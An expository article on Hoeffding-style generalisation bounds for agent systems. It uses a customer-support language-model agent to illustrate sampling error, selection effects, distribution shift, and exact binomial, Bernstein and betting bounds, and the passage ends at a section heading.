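# Hoeffding-style generalisation bounds for learned agent systems, and their dependence on the training distribution

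## What a generalisation bound promises

A generalisation bound is a result in statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what can be inferred from finite data about a learned system's future performance. It uses the system's average score on a sample of cases to set a ceiling on its average score over the whole population behind the sample. The ceiling holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. The simplest bounds rest on an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Once the system is fixed, they use only its scores, so they apply equally to a three-line rule and to a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. They require a sample drawn in a particular way, and this requirement causes much of the difficulty in applying them to real systems.

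### The terms, by way of one example

Suppose a company has built a customer-service agent from a language model (a program trained to produce text), a prompt, and a few tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. This is an *agent system*, which here means any learned policy, prompted or fine-tuned model, or combination of models and tools that someone can run on a case and score.

The company also has an archive of last month's support tickets. A *task* is one ticket together with the state of the customer's account when the ticket arrived. An *episode* is one complete run of the agent on one ticket, however many messages and database queries it takes. A reviewer gives each episode a *loss* of 0 if the agent solved the customer's problem and 1 if it failed.

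Scoring every failure as 1 treats all failures as equally serious. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen, gives the example of a fire alarm: calling out the brigade for nothing costs 2,000 kroner, while missing a real fire costs a house worth 3,000,000. For the support agent, a clumsy answer about delivery times and a leaked home address each count as one failure, so a bound on the 0/1 loss cannot distinguish between them.

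The *training distribution*, written P, is the probability distribution that the company's tasks came from. Here, drawing from P means picking a ticket from last month's archive, with every ticket equally likely. A sample is *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) if every draw follows the same distribution and no draw affects another. Drawing tickets without replacement breaks independence, since no ticket can come up twice, but Seldin notes that Hoeffding's inequality still holds for this kind of sampling. It need not hold for a sample of the 500 most recent tickets, because a single outage could fill that sample with near-copies of one complaint.

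Three averages now need separate names. The *training loss* is the average loss on tickets that helped to build or select the agent, for instance those on which engineers tuned the prompt. The *held-out loss* is the average on tickets that played no part in either. Say the company sets aside 500 random tickets, runs the finished agent on them and counts 60 failures, which makes a held-out loss of 0.12. The *expected loss* is the mean over the whole distribution P. In symbols, with h for the agent, S for a sample of n tasks t_1 to t_n, and E for the mean:

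L_S(h) = (1/n) × [loss(h, t_1) + … + loss(h, t_n)]

L_P(h) = E[loss(h, t)], with t drawn from P

If the agent behaves randomly, as language models usually do, the mean in the second line is also taken over that randomness. With a 0/1 loss, L_P(h) is the probability that the agent fails a randomly drawn ticket, and estimating it is the same problem as estimating a coin's bias from a run of flips. The company could in principle replay the entire archive and pay reviewers to score every episode, but sampling avoids that expense. When tasks come from an open-ended source, there is no complete archive to score.

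Training loss can be a very poor guide to expected loss. Seldin illustrates this with the *1-nearest-neighbour* rule, which answers each new case by copying the answer of the most similar stored case. Its training loss is zero because every stored case is most similar to itself, but its expected loss is usually well above zero. For the same reason, a support agent that had memorised last month's resolutions would do very well on last month's tickets, even if it did poorly on new ones.

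When a model is fine-tuned, small changes to its parameters almost never change an episode's loss from 1 to 0, so the 0/1 loss gives the training algorithm almost no information about how to improve the model. Cho (2025) explains in *Machine Learning*, a New York University lecture note, that training therefore minimises a smoother substitute. The engineers' training dashboard may well show that substitute, but a bound on the agent's failure rate has to start from the 0/1 losses themselves.

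### Three questions in one

A manager who asks whether the agent will work on new data is asking three questions at once, each with a different answer and a different remedy.

Sampling error is the difference between the average on a sample and the mean of the distribution the sample came from. If the agent's expected loss were 0.12, about 19 in 20 batches of 500 tickets would show a failure rate between 9% and 15%. This variation is due to chance, and a larger sample reduces it.

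Another question is how much selection has made the system's average loss look better than its expected loss. Suppose the team had written forty prompts, run all of them on the same 500 tickets and kept the best, and that all forty had an expected loss of 0.12, with unrelated failures. The winner would typically show a loss near 0.09, though it would be no better than the others. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once: with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye. Whether data are held out therefore depends on how the team has used them, not on what the file is called. If engineers compare two agents on the 500 tickets and keep the better one, those tickets have helped to select it, and a valid estimate of its loss needs either fresh tickets or a correction that grows with the number of candidates.

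The tickets that the agent meets in use follow some *deployment distribution* Q, which may differ from P. This is called distribution shift. For example, the company may launch a product or raise its prices next month, and customers will write in about things that no ticket in the archive mentions. Seldin notes that the standard bounds assume that the sample is i.i.d. and that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample, and warns that the results are not valid without these assumptions.

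A line of bookkeeping shows how these fit together. The manager wants to know how far the agent's loss in use can lie above the loss on the sample, and that gap splits in two:

L_Q(h) − L_S(h) = [L_P(h) − L_S(h)] + [L_Q(h) − L_P(h)]

Sampling error and selection contribute to the gap between P and the sample, while distribution shift accounts for all of the gap between Q and P. An ordinary generalisation bound limits only the first gap. For example, a million scored tickets from last month would determine L_P very precisely but would not change L_Q − L_P.

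### The general form

With probability at least 1 − delta, the expected loss is at most the observed loss plus a margin:

Pr[ L_P(h) ≤ L_S(h) + margin ] ≥ 1 − delta

Pr is the probability over random draws of the sample S from P. *Delta* is the probability that the bound fails. Whoever states the bound must choose delta before looking at the scores, because Hoeffding's inequality does not hold for a delta chosen to suit the data. The margin shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and widens with a smaller delta or if the same tasks were also used to choose the agent.

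For the support agent, with 500 held-out tickets and delta set at 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 5.5 percentage points. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is at most about 17.5% on tickets drawn the same way as the sample. People often leave out that last condition when they repeat the number.

### What delta does and does not mean

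The probability in the bound comes from the random choice of sample. The agent's expected loss is unknown, but it is fixed before the sample is drawn. If a thousand teams each drew their own 500 tickets and tested the same agent, they would get different observed losses and therefore different ceilings. Delta limits the share of ceilings expected to fall below the true expected loss. With delta set to 0.05, that would be no more than fifty of the thousand on average.

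The 95% describes how reliably the bound holds over random draws of the sample. After the draw, the ceiling of 17.5% is either correct or incorrect, so the bound does not imply a 95% chance that this agent's failure rate is under 17.5%. The usual way of writing the bound invites that reading because it puts the expected loss on the left, as if it were the uncertain quantity. Seldin keeps this convention but reminds readers that it means the observed loss, with probability at least 1 − delta, does not fall below the expected loss by more than the margin. To attach a probability to the failure rate itself, one would have to say beforehand how plausible each failure rate was, and the bound uses no such judgement. Confusing the two readings rarely misleads anyone in casual use, but the difference matters when there is strong outside evidence about the agent, because the 95% takes no account of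 it.

Delta limits how often a random sample produces a bound that doesn't hold, and is separate from the agent's failure rate. A delta of 0.05 means this happens for at most 5% of samples, while a loss of 0.12 means the agent failed 12% of its tickets. An agent can have a high loss with a small delta, or the reverse.

A sample also doesn't reveal whether it is misleading. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, and someone who saw only those flips would have good reason to think it biased. Such a run is extremely unlikely, but a delta of 0.05 allows for a misleading sample up to 5% of the time. A company that issued a new ceiling every month from a fresh sample could be wrong as often as once in twenty months on average, without knowing which months were wrong.

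### An average over tasks

The guarantee applies to L_P(h), the mean loss over the whole distribution, and doesn't bound the loss on any particular ticket. Two agents can each have an expected loss of 0.12 but fail on different tickets. One fails about one ticket in eight, whatever the subject. The other fails every refund dispute, which make up 12% of the archive, and handles everything else correctly. If each fails 60 of the 500 held-out tickets, both get the same upper bound on expected loss, even though the second agent fails every customer with a refund dispute.

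Examining the scores for refund disputes separately can reveal this, but it requires a separate bound based on a smaller sample. With 60 refund tickets, the margin at the same delta is about 16 points instead of 5.5, so guarantees for narrow groups of tasks quickly become loose. A bound on the average also doesn't determine whether the agent will succeed on a single future ticket.

The bound also does not strictly limit next month's failure rate, even if nothing about the customers changes. The next 1,000 tickets are themselves a sample, so their failure rate will vary around the expected loss. If the expected loss were at the ceiling of 17.5%, a month at 19% would be unremarkable and would not show that the bound had failed.

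### Origins

Bernoulli's theorem guarantees that the frequency of an event in independent trials approaches its probability as the number of trials grows. Hoeffding's 1963 inequalities bound the probability of a given gap between the two at every finite sample size, and this bound falls exponentially as the sample grows. They require only that the sampled quantities be independent and lie within known limits. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding’s inequalities*, writes that they have had a considerable impact on probability and statistics, and dates the first improvement on them to 1995.

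Hoeffding's result on its own covers one average for a system fixed in advance, whereas a learner looks at the data and then picks from many candidates. Vapnik and Chervonenkis studied the corresponding problem in probability in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They asked when the frequencies of a whole class of events, all measured on the same sample, converge together to their probabilities. They had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968, but the proofs did not appear until 1971.

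Computer scientists took up the subject later, with a different concern, which was how much computation learning requires. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) treated learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming, and asked which classes of concepts a machine can learn in a polynomial number of steps, meaning a number that stays manageable as the problem grows. Guarantees in this tradition are called "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to 1 − delta and "approximately" to the error they allow. They hold for a distribution of any shape, provided it stays the same between learning and use.

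## Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed agent system

Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin in the simplest case, where the team finishes the agent before drawing the test tasks. Finishing the agent means fixing everything about the system that affects an episode's loss: the model's weights, the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and the scoring rule. The agent may behave randomly, but it may not carry notes from one test task to the next, because its loss on one task would then depend on the others. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes the procedure as a game in which a learner commits to a system without any knowledge of the test examples, and a verifier then draws the examples and computes the bound.

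### The derivation

We want to bound the probability that the observed loss L_S is well below the expected loss L_P. Let X_i be the loss on task i, and let D_i = L_P − X_i be its shortfall from the expected loss. The average of the D_i is L_P − L_S, so we need to bound the probability that this average is at least ε.

The proof starts from Markov's inequality. For any quantity Y that is never negative, and any positive number a,

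Pr[Y ≥ a] ≤ E[Y] / a

If Y reached the threshold a more often than this, those occasions alone would push its mean above E[Y]. The inequality is weak on its own. Seldin applies it to ten flips of a fair coin and gets a bound of 5/8 on the probability of eight or more heads, although the true probability is about 0.055. He also points out that the bound for an average doesn't depend on the number of flips, so it can't help decide how much data to collect.

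Applying Markov's inequality to an exponential cures this. Pick any positive number λ. The D_i add up to at least nε exactly when e^(λ(D_1 + … + D_n)) is at least e^(λnε), and an exponential is never negative, so

Pr[L_P − L_S ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−λnε) × E[e^(λ(D_1 + … + D_n))]

So far the argument has assumed nothing about how the tasks arose. The next step does. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent quantities the mean of a product equals the product of the means:

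E[e^(λ(D_1 + … + D_n))] = E[e^(λD_1)] × … × E[e^(λD_n)]

Seldin stresses that the proof fails at this step without independence, and that for some dependent sequences the average never approaches the mean. In an extreme case, the "sample" is one ticket copied 1,000 times. A pass/fail agent that always treats the same ticket the same way then scores either 0 or 1, and the extra 999 copies add no information. This step also needs the agent to be fixed. If the team picks an agent after looking at the scores, the chosen agent's loss on each task depends, through that choice, on all the other tasks, and the product no longer splits.

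Each factor now needs a limit of its own, which *Hoeffding's lemma* provides. If D has mean zero and lies in an interval of width B, then

E[e^(λD)] ≤ e^(λ²B²/8)

The graph of e^(λD) curves upwards, so between the two ends of the interval it lies below the straight line joining its end points. The mean of a straight-line function of D depends only on the mean of D, which is zero. Replacing the curve with the line therefore gives an upper bound on the mean of e^(λD) that holds for every distribution with that mean on that interval. The bound is exact when D takes only the two end values.

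Seldin writes the logarithm of this upper bound as a function of u = λB. The function and its slope are both zero at u = 0, and its second derivative has the form q(1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, Taylor's theorem implies that the logarithm is at most u²/8.

The lemma requires a known loss range, which supplies B. A loss on a scale wider than 0 to 1 gets a proportionally wider margin. The lemma also requires D to have mean zero, which holds for every task in the sample because they all come from P, the distribution whose expected loss appears in the bound.

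With n factors of this size, the limit becomes

Pr[L_P − L_S ≥ ε] ≤ e^(nλ²B²/8 − λnε)

and λ is still free. The exponent is a quadratic in λ, smallest at λ = 4ε/B², and this value gives Hoeffding's inequality:

Pr[L_P − L_S ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−2nε²/B²)

Choosing the best λ requires no new assumption. As Seldin notes, the best λ does not depend on the sample, so we can fix it in advance and avoid the selection that tuning it to the data would involve. For the ten coin flips, the finished inequality gives 0.165, which is much better than 5/8 but still about three times the true probability.

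In this form the inequality turns a gap into a probability. A company usually wants the reverse: it has decided how often it can accept being wrong, and asks how large a margin that requires. Setting the right-hand side equal to delta and solving for ε gives

L_P(h) ≤ L_S(h) + B × sqrt( ln(1/delta) / (2n) ), with probability at least 1 − delta

The same argument with the signs reversed gives a lower bound on the expected loss. To make both bounds hold together, we split delta equally between them, which replaces ln(1/delta) with ln(2/delta). The upper bound alone is enough to claim that an agent's failure rate is at most a given value.

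### How many tasks a margin takes

For a pass/fail loss, B = 1. If delta = 0.05, ln(1/delta) is about 3.00, so with n = 1,000 held-out tickets the margin is sqrt(3.00/2,000), or about 0.039. If the support agent fails 80 of the 1,000 tickets, its observed loss is 0.08 and the upper bound on its expected loss is 0.119.

Solving the formula for n tells a team how many tasks to collect before it starts:

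n = B² × ln(1/delta) / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.01 requires 14,979 tasks, or about 15,000. If a reviewer spends five minutes scoring each episode, 1,000 tickets take about 83 hours and 15,000 take about 1,250. The required number of tasks is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

Confidence is much cheaper, because delta appears only inside a logarithm:

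| delta | Margin with 1,000 tasks | Tasks needed for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.039 | 14,979 |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 23,026 |
| 0.001 | 0.059 | 34,539 |
| 0.000001 | 0.083 | 69,078 |

From the first row to the last, the permitted rate of failed bounds becomes 50,000 times smaller, while the number of tasks required grows only 4.6 times. A team that is uneasy about a 5% chance of a misleading sample can therefore reduce it to almost nothing with a modest increase in tasks, but shrinking the margin by a similar factor would take far more. The margin also doesn't depend on the size of the archive, so a thousand random tickets give the same margin whether they come from twenty thousand or twenty million.

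### The exact binomial bound

The derivation used only the range of the loss. When every episode scores 0 or 1, much more is known. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, notes that the number of errors a fixed system makes on independent test examples follows a binomial distribution, the distribution of heads in a run of flips of a biased coin. Its only unknown is the failure rate p. For any candidate value of p, a computer can work out the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in n tasks:

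Pr[k or fewer failures] = sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks out of n. The exact upper bound is the largest p for which this probability is still at least delta. Any higher failure rate would have made a result as good as the observed one too improbable.

Langford traces this kind of interval to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and considers the bound essentially perfectly tight. Unless the true failure rate is very low, the bound fails on about a fraction delta of samples, so it can hardly be tightened.

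The calculation is easiest when the agent passes every task. The probability of no failures is then (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to delta gives a ceiling on p of about 0.3% for n = 1,000 and delta = 0.05. Langford simplifies this ceiling to ln(1/delta)/n, or roughly 3/n at this delta. Hoeffding's ceiling for the same flawless run is 3.9%. To show a failure rate of at most 1%, a company needs 299 tasks without a failure by the exact method and about 15,000 by Hoeffding's.

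With 1,000 tasks and delta = 0.05, the two ceilings compare as follows:

| Failures observed | Hoeffding's ceiling | Exact binomial ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 80 | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| 500 | 53.9% | 52.6% |

Engineers also apply the exact bound outside classification. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) uses data to estimate the region of states that a controlled system can reach. The method then draws a fresh set of scenarios, counts how many leave the estimated region, and inverts the binomial formula to bound the true violation rate. The same calculation works for a customer support agent because it needs only a count of failures among independent trials.

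### Why Hoeffding's bound is loose at low failure rates

The observed failure rate over n tasks typically differs from the true rate p by about sqrt(p(1 − p)/n), its standard deviation. With 1,000 tasks, this is 1.6 percentage points for an agent that fails half the time and 0.3 points for one that fails 1% of the time. The second agent's score is much more stable, but Hoeffding's margin is 3.9 points for both.

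The lemma removes the stability from the calculation when it replaces q(1 − q) with 1/4. This is the variance of a fair coin and the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, so someone who knows only the range has to allow for it. The margin is therefore wide enough for an agent that fails half its tasks, even when the test showed 80 failures in 1,000, or none.

When no failures are observed, the exact upper bound on the failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n and Hoeffding's in proportion to 1/sqrt(n), so the ratio between them grows with more data. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes statistical tests motivated by language models, includes a test of how often answers are ridiculous, a rate that should be close to zero. The paper describes Hoeffding's bound as extremely loose for rates this low. With the Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's that adapts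 to the failure rate, the test needed fewer than 10,000 samples.

Hoeffding's margin is too wide even when the variance isn't low. At 500 failures in 1,000, the variance figure of 1/4 is accurate, but the margin is still 3.9 points, compared with an exact margin of 2.6. This remaining slack comes from the first step, because Markov's inequality overstates the probability of a large deviation even when applied to an exponential.

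Langford shows how the bounds fit together. For pass/fail losses there is no need for Hoeffding's lemma, since one can calculate E[e^(λD)] directly. Doing so gives the Chernoff bound, for any observed rate q = k/n below p:

Pr[k or fewer failures] ≤ e^(−n × KL(q, p)), where KL(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two rates are. It is always at least 2(p − q)², and putting this simpler expression in its place gives back Hoeffding's bound. Langford also lists a formula that keeps most of the benefit and still fits on a pocket calculator:

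L_P ≤ L_S + sqrt( 2 × L_S × ln(1/delta) / n ) + 2 × ln(1/delta) / n

For 80 failures in 1,000 this gives 10.8%, between the exact 9.6% and Hoeffding's 11.9%. For no failures it gives 0.6%.

A more familiar shortcut assumes the score follows a bell curve and adds two standard deviations, estimated from the test itself. This can understate the failure rate, which is worse than giving a loose bound. After a test with no failures, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the method puts the failure rate at exactly zero with no uncertainty, however few tasks the agent attempted. Hoeffding's bound stays wide when there are few tasks. Langford compared the shortcut with the exact bound on decision trees trained on a collection of public datasets, and found that the shortcut also produced intervals that ran below 0 or above 1.

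### Why people still use it

There is little reason to report Hoeffding's upper bound for a fixed agent with pass/fail scores. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using the exact binomial bound when the loss is always 0 or 1, and any laptop can compute it.

Many losses, however, are not pass/fail. A reviewer might give partial credit, or the loss might be the share of a checklist that the agent missed. The binomial formula doesn't apply to such scores, while Hoeffding's bound needs only their range. The same 2021 paper gives a sharper method for these scores, combining a tighter version of Hoeffding's inequality with an inequality due to Bentkus. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) uses an improved lemma from Hoeffding's 1963 paper and gets margins that shrink like 1/n when the observed average is zero. No formula gives these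 margins directly, so a computer has to find them by repeatedly halving an interval.

*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) shows how these methods are related by deriving the margin from a general limit on the exponential mean. A limit based on the range gives Hoeffding's formula, and one that also uses the variance gives a smaller margin when the scores vary little. Both derivations use Markov's inequality in the same way. But a limit based on the variance requires knowing the variance or estimating it from the same limited data, whereas the range is usually set by the design of the score.

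Hoeffding's bound also has a closed form, which *Understanding Understanding* notes as an advantage over the Chernoff bound, which needs numerical approximation. The formula shows how the margin depends on n and delta before anyone runs an episode. It gives a safe sample size, though often a much larger one than a reliable agent turns out to need. The exponential is also easy to sum over many candidate agents, which is why so much of learning theory uses the bound despite its looseness.

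### Predicting the score on a second test set

The 11.9% ceiling applies to L_P. The failure rate on the next 100 tickets, or on an auditor's fresh test, will vary around L_P, so a ceiling on that rate needs a margin that covers the sampling error of both the original test and the new sample.

Let T be a second, independent sample of m tasks from P, with average loss L_T. Hoeffding's 1963 paper covers this case in a corollary on the difference between two sample means, which JanO, in *Hoeffding inequality for the difference of two sample means?*, a question on the website Physics Forums, quotes for losses between 0 and 1. For a range of B it becomes

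Pr[L_T − L_S ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−2ε² / (B² × (1/n + 1/m)))

No new proof is necessary. The difference L_T − L_S is one long sum of n + m independent terms, in which each score from the first test has a range of B/n and each score from the second a range of B/m. Seldin states Hoeffding's inequality in a form that allows every term its own range, with the sum of the squared ranges in the exponent. Here that sum is n × (B/n)² + m × (B/m)², which equals B² × (1/n + 1/m). The new margin is therefore

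B × sqrt( (ln(1/delta) / 2) × (1/n + 1/m) )

and the probability 1 − delta now refers to the draw of both samples.

After 80 failures in 1,000 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 13.5% for another 1,000 tasks and 20.8% for the next 100. More testing beforehand would barely lower the second bound, because even if the company knew the expected loss exactly, the margin for 100 future tasks would only fall from 12.8 to 12.2 percentage points. For a single future task, the margin exceeds 100 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous.

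An auditor who finds 15 failures in 100 fresh tickets has therefore not refuted the ceiling of 11.9%. A failure rate above 20.8%, however, would give the auditor good reason to check whether the agent had changed between the two tests or some of the tickets had not come from P. If the agent was the same and all the tickets came from P, then before either test there was at most a 5% chance of so large a gap between the two failure rates.

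## Why the loss must have a known range

A loss with ten times the range gets ten times the Hoeffding margin and, because the sample-size formula contains B squared, needs a hundred times as many tasks. With delta = 0.05:

| Loss range B | Margin with 1,000 tasks | Tasks needed for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 14,979 |
| 100 | 3.9 | about 1.5 million |
| 1,000 | 39 | about 150 million |

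Changing the units doesn't help. If the company scores its agent in hundreds of kroner instead of kroner, the margin and the expected loss both shrink by a factor of 100. The size of the range matters relative to the average loss the company hopes to detect, and for money this ratio can be very large. In Seldin's fire-alarm example, a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner, so a test on 1,000 cases would leave a margin of about 116,000 kroner per case, or 58 times the cost of a false alarm.

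### A disaster the sample misses

Suppose the company weighs the support agent's failures by severity, counting only leaked home addresses. It assigns a loss of 1,000 to a ticket with a leak and 0 to every other ticket. If the agent leaks an address on one ticket in 10,000, its expected loss is 0.1 per ticket. A sample of 1,000 tickets contains no leak with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, so the company will most likely see a loss of 0 on every ticket in the sample.

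With B = 1,000, Hoeffding's upper bound for those zeros is about 39, which is correct but nearly 400 times the true expected loss. An engineer who finds this too high might set B = 1 because no loss in the test exceeded 1. The bound then drops to 0.039, less than half the true expected loss. The company's choice of delta = 0.05 should limit such failures to 5% of samples, but with B = 1 they occur in about 90%.

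If a loss can fall outside the assumed interval, however rarely, the proof fails at Hoeffding's lemma. The lemma bounds an exponential curve from above by the straight line joining its values at the two ends of the interval, and outside the interval that line lies below the curve.

The largest loss in a sample is often well below the true maximum, especially when the worst outcomes are rare, so the upper bound B has to come from somewhere other than the sample. It can come from the design of the score, such as a checklist of twenty items, or from a hard limit in the system, such as a refund tool that rejects any amount above a set figure.

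Because the leak loss takes only two values, the exact binomial bound also applies. With no leaks in 1,000 tickets, it puts the leak probability at 0.3% or less and the expected loss at about 3.0 or less. No valid method that assumes only a loss between 0 and 1,000 can give a smaller upper bound on this sample. An agent that leaked on just under 0.3% of tickets would still handle 1,000 tickets without a leak slightly more than 5% of the time, so a method that gave a smaller bound would be wrong too often for that agent. The gap between 0.1 and 3.0 is therefore due to the small sample. Hoeffding's formula adds the rest, from 3.0 to 39, and better formulas can remove most of that.

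### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no method, however clever, can do without a known range.

Take any method that turns n losses into a ceiling on the expected loss, and any ordinary distribution of losses, F. Suppose that on samples from F the method gives a ceiling below some number c with probability r. Now alter F slightly by replacing the loss, with a small probability p, by a disaster of size M. A sample of n losses contains no disaster with probability (1 − p)^n, and such a sample has the same distribution as a sample from F. The method therefore still gives a ceiling below c with probability at least (1 − p)^n × r.

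But M can be as large as we like, and choosing it larger than c/p pushes the expected loss above c, which makes all those ceilings false. A method that may be wrong at most a fraction delta of the time, whatever the distribution, therefore needs (1 − p)^n × r ≤ delta. Since p can be arbitrarily small, r cannot exceed delta. The same holds for every c, however large. So with delta = 0.05, the method must return an infinite ceiling at least 95% of the time on harmless data from F.

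*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the textbook version of the theorem for quantities with no upper or lower limit, where even an interval for the mean is impossible to obtain. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that the theorem also covers plans that decide after each observation whether to take another, so testing until the results look settled doesn't help.

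The theorem also applies to bell-curve intervals, although they need no range. They become accurate as n grows for any single distribution with a finite variance, but the sample size needed depends on the distribution, and no number of tasks is enough for all of them. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, set aside such approximations and the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, because they wanted a guarantee for every distribution and every n. On a thousand zeros, the bootstrap and the bell curve both give an interval of zero width.

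If only one end of the loss's range is known, the sample can bound the expected loss on only one side. Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation*, points out that when losses can't go below zero, the sample gives a lower bound on the expected loss but no upper bound. An auditor can then show that an agent is too expensive, but the company can't show that it is cheap enough. With rewards, the company needs a lower bound instead. If it measures revenue per ticket, which is never negative, it can guarantee that the average is at least some amount.

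The exponential argument behind Hoeffding's bound is of little use for such lower bounds. According to *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method* (2015), it does no better than Markov's inequality when a non-negative quantity has no upper limit. At delta = 0.05, an observed average of 40 would then guarantee only that the expected value is at least 2. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, have since built much stronger tests for this one-sided problem. One of them extends the exact binomial test to any non-negative quantity.

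### Paying less for a large range

Inequalities due to Bernstein and Bennett replace Hoeffding's worst-case variance with the loss's own variance V, which is far smaller when large losses are rare. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give Bennett's inequality for losses between 0 and 1. For a range of B it becomes

L_P ≤ L_S + sqrt( 2V × ln(1/delta) / n ) + B × ln(1/delta) / (3n)

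The range now appears only in the last term, which shrinks like 1/n. In the leak example, V is about 100 and the ceiling after a clean sample is about 1.8. The ceiling can be lower than 3.0 because it uses the variance, which is extra information the company is unlikely to have. V depends on the leak probability, so anyone who knew V could work out the expected loss without a test.

The *empirical Bernstein bound* uses the sample variance V_n instead:

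L_P ≤ L_S + sqrt( 2V_n × ln(2/delta) / n ) + 7B × ln(2/delta) / (3(n − 1))

Maurer and Pontil prove the bound by splitting delta in half. One half covers the chance that Bennett's inequality fails, and the other covers the chance that the sample standard deviation understates the true one by more than B × sqrt(2 ln(2/delta)/(n − 1)). Replacing the true standard deviation in Bennett's formula with the sample one plus this margin adds 2 to the coefficient 1/3 in the last term, which makes 7/3.

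When all thousand sampled losses are zero, the sample variance V_n is 0, but the bound's margin for sampling error still allows for a true standard deviation of up to 86 (the actual value is 10). The resulting upper bound on the expected loss is 8.6, less than a quarter of Hoeffding's.

Suppose the loss is the share of a checklist that the agent missed, so B = 1, and 1,000 tickets give an average loss of 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Hoeffding's margin is 0.039, which gives an upper bound of 0.119 on the expected loss. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.017, which gives an upper bound of 0.097.

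The empirical Bernstein margin isn't always narrower than Hoeffding's. It grows to 0.052 when the standard deviation is 0.5, about the highest possible, and with fifty tasks or fewer it is wider than Hoeffding's even if every score is identical. The company also has to pick its formula before seeing the scores, or divide delta between the two, because the lower of the two ceilings is wrong whenever either one is wrong.

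Betting-based bounds do better still. Rescale the losses to lie between 0 and 1, and imagine a gambler who doubts that the expected loss is as high as some value R. She starts with a wealth of 1. Before each task she chooses a stake ν between 0 and 1, using only the results so far, and after the task her wealth is multiplied by

1 − ν × (X − R)

where X is the loss on that task. Losses below R make her richer. If the expected loss really is R, each bet is fair, her expected wealth stays at 1, and an extension of Markov's inequality limits the chance that she ever reaches 1/delta to delta. At delta = 0.05 she needs to reach 20. If she does, the company can reject R, and the ceiling is the lowest value it can reject in this way.

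*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* adapts a betting bound from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. With the paper's rule for choosing the stakes, the thousand zeros give a ceiling of about 3.1, almost as low as the exact binomial bound, even though the calculation does not assume that the loss takes only two values. In simulations with a million repetitions per setting, the betting bound was the tightest for every non-binary distribution tested. The paper recommends it for all non-binary bounded losses.

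The betting argument still needs a known range for the loss. It applies Markov's inequality to the gambler's wealth, which must therefore never be negative, and a loss far above the assumed maximum could make it negative.

### Giving the loss a range

When a loss has no natural maximum, the company can impose one by *clipping*, which counts every loss above a cap c as exactly c, so B becomes c. In the leak example, a cap of 1 gives a ceiling of 0.039. That ceiling was false for the expected unclipped loss, but it is correct for the expected clipped loss, which is 0.0001. Quoting it without the cap repeats the original mistake.

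Getting back to the real loss requires a limit on what the clipping removed. For any loss x that isn't negative, the excess over c is at most x²/(4c), since the difference between the two sides is a perfect square. If the company knows that the mean of the squared loss is at most M, then

L_P ≤ (average clipped loss) + c × sqrt( ln(1/delta) / (2n) ) + M/(4c)

For the leak, M is 100, and a cap of 25 gives a ceiling of about 2.0. That ceiling depends heavily on the assumption, which limits the expected loss to 10 even without data and can't be checked from a thousand zeros.

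A company can also cap its actual losses, rather than just clipping them in the analysis, by buying insurance that covers everything above 25 per ticket. This doesn't limit the harm to the customer.

The usual training loss for language models has the same problem. This loss, called *log-loss* or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

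Smoothing gives the log-loss a known range by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Sanae Lotfi and co-authors used it in 2023 to obtain generalisation bounds for large language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.01, every token gets a probability of at least 1 in 5 million, so the log-loss is at most about 15.4. The mixing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.01. With 1,000 independently drawn tokens, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.6.

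Smoothing is a much better tradeoff than clipping, because a loss that grows only logarithmically can be limited with little smoothing. But unlike clipping, which changes the score, smoothing changes the model, so the bound covers only the smoothed version. If a company deploys the original model, its log-loss has no upper limit.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, give each candidate model its own loss range without changing the model or the score. They assume that a model's outputs never exceed some size a on the inputs it can receive, and that the loss changes by at most ℓ per unit change in output. The loss range for that model is then at most 2ℓa, and Hoeffding's lemma applies. This range comes from the model's structure and the permitted inputs, not from the losses observed in the sample, but it requires the inputs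 to have a known limit.

### Assuming something about the tail

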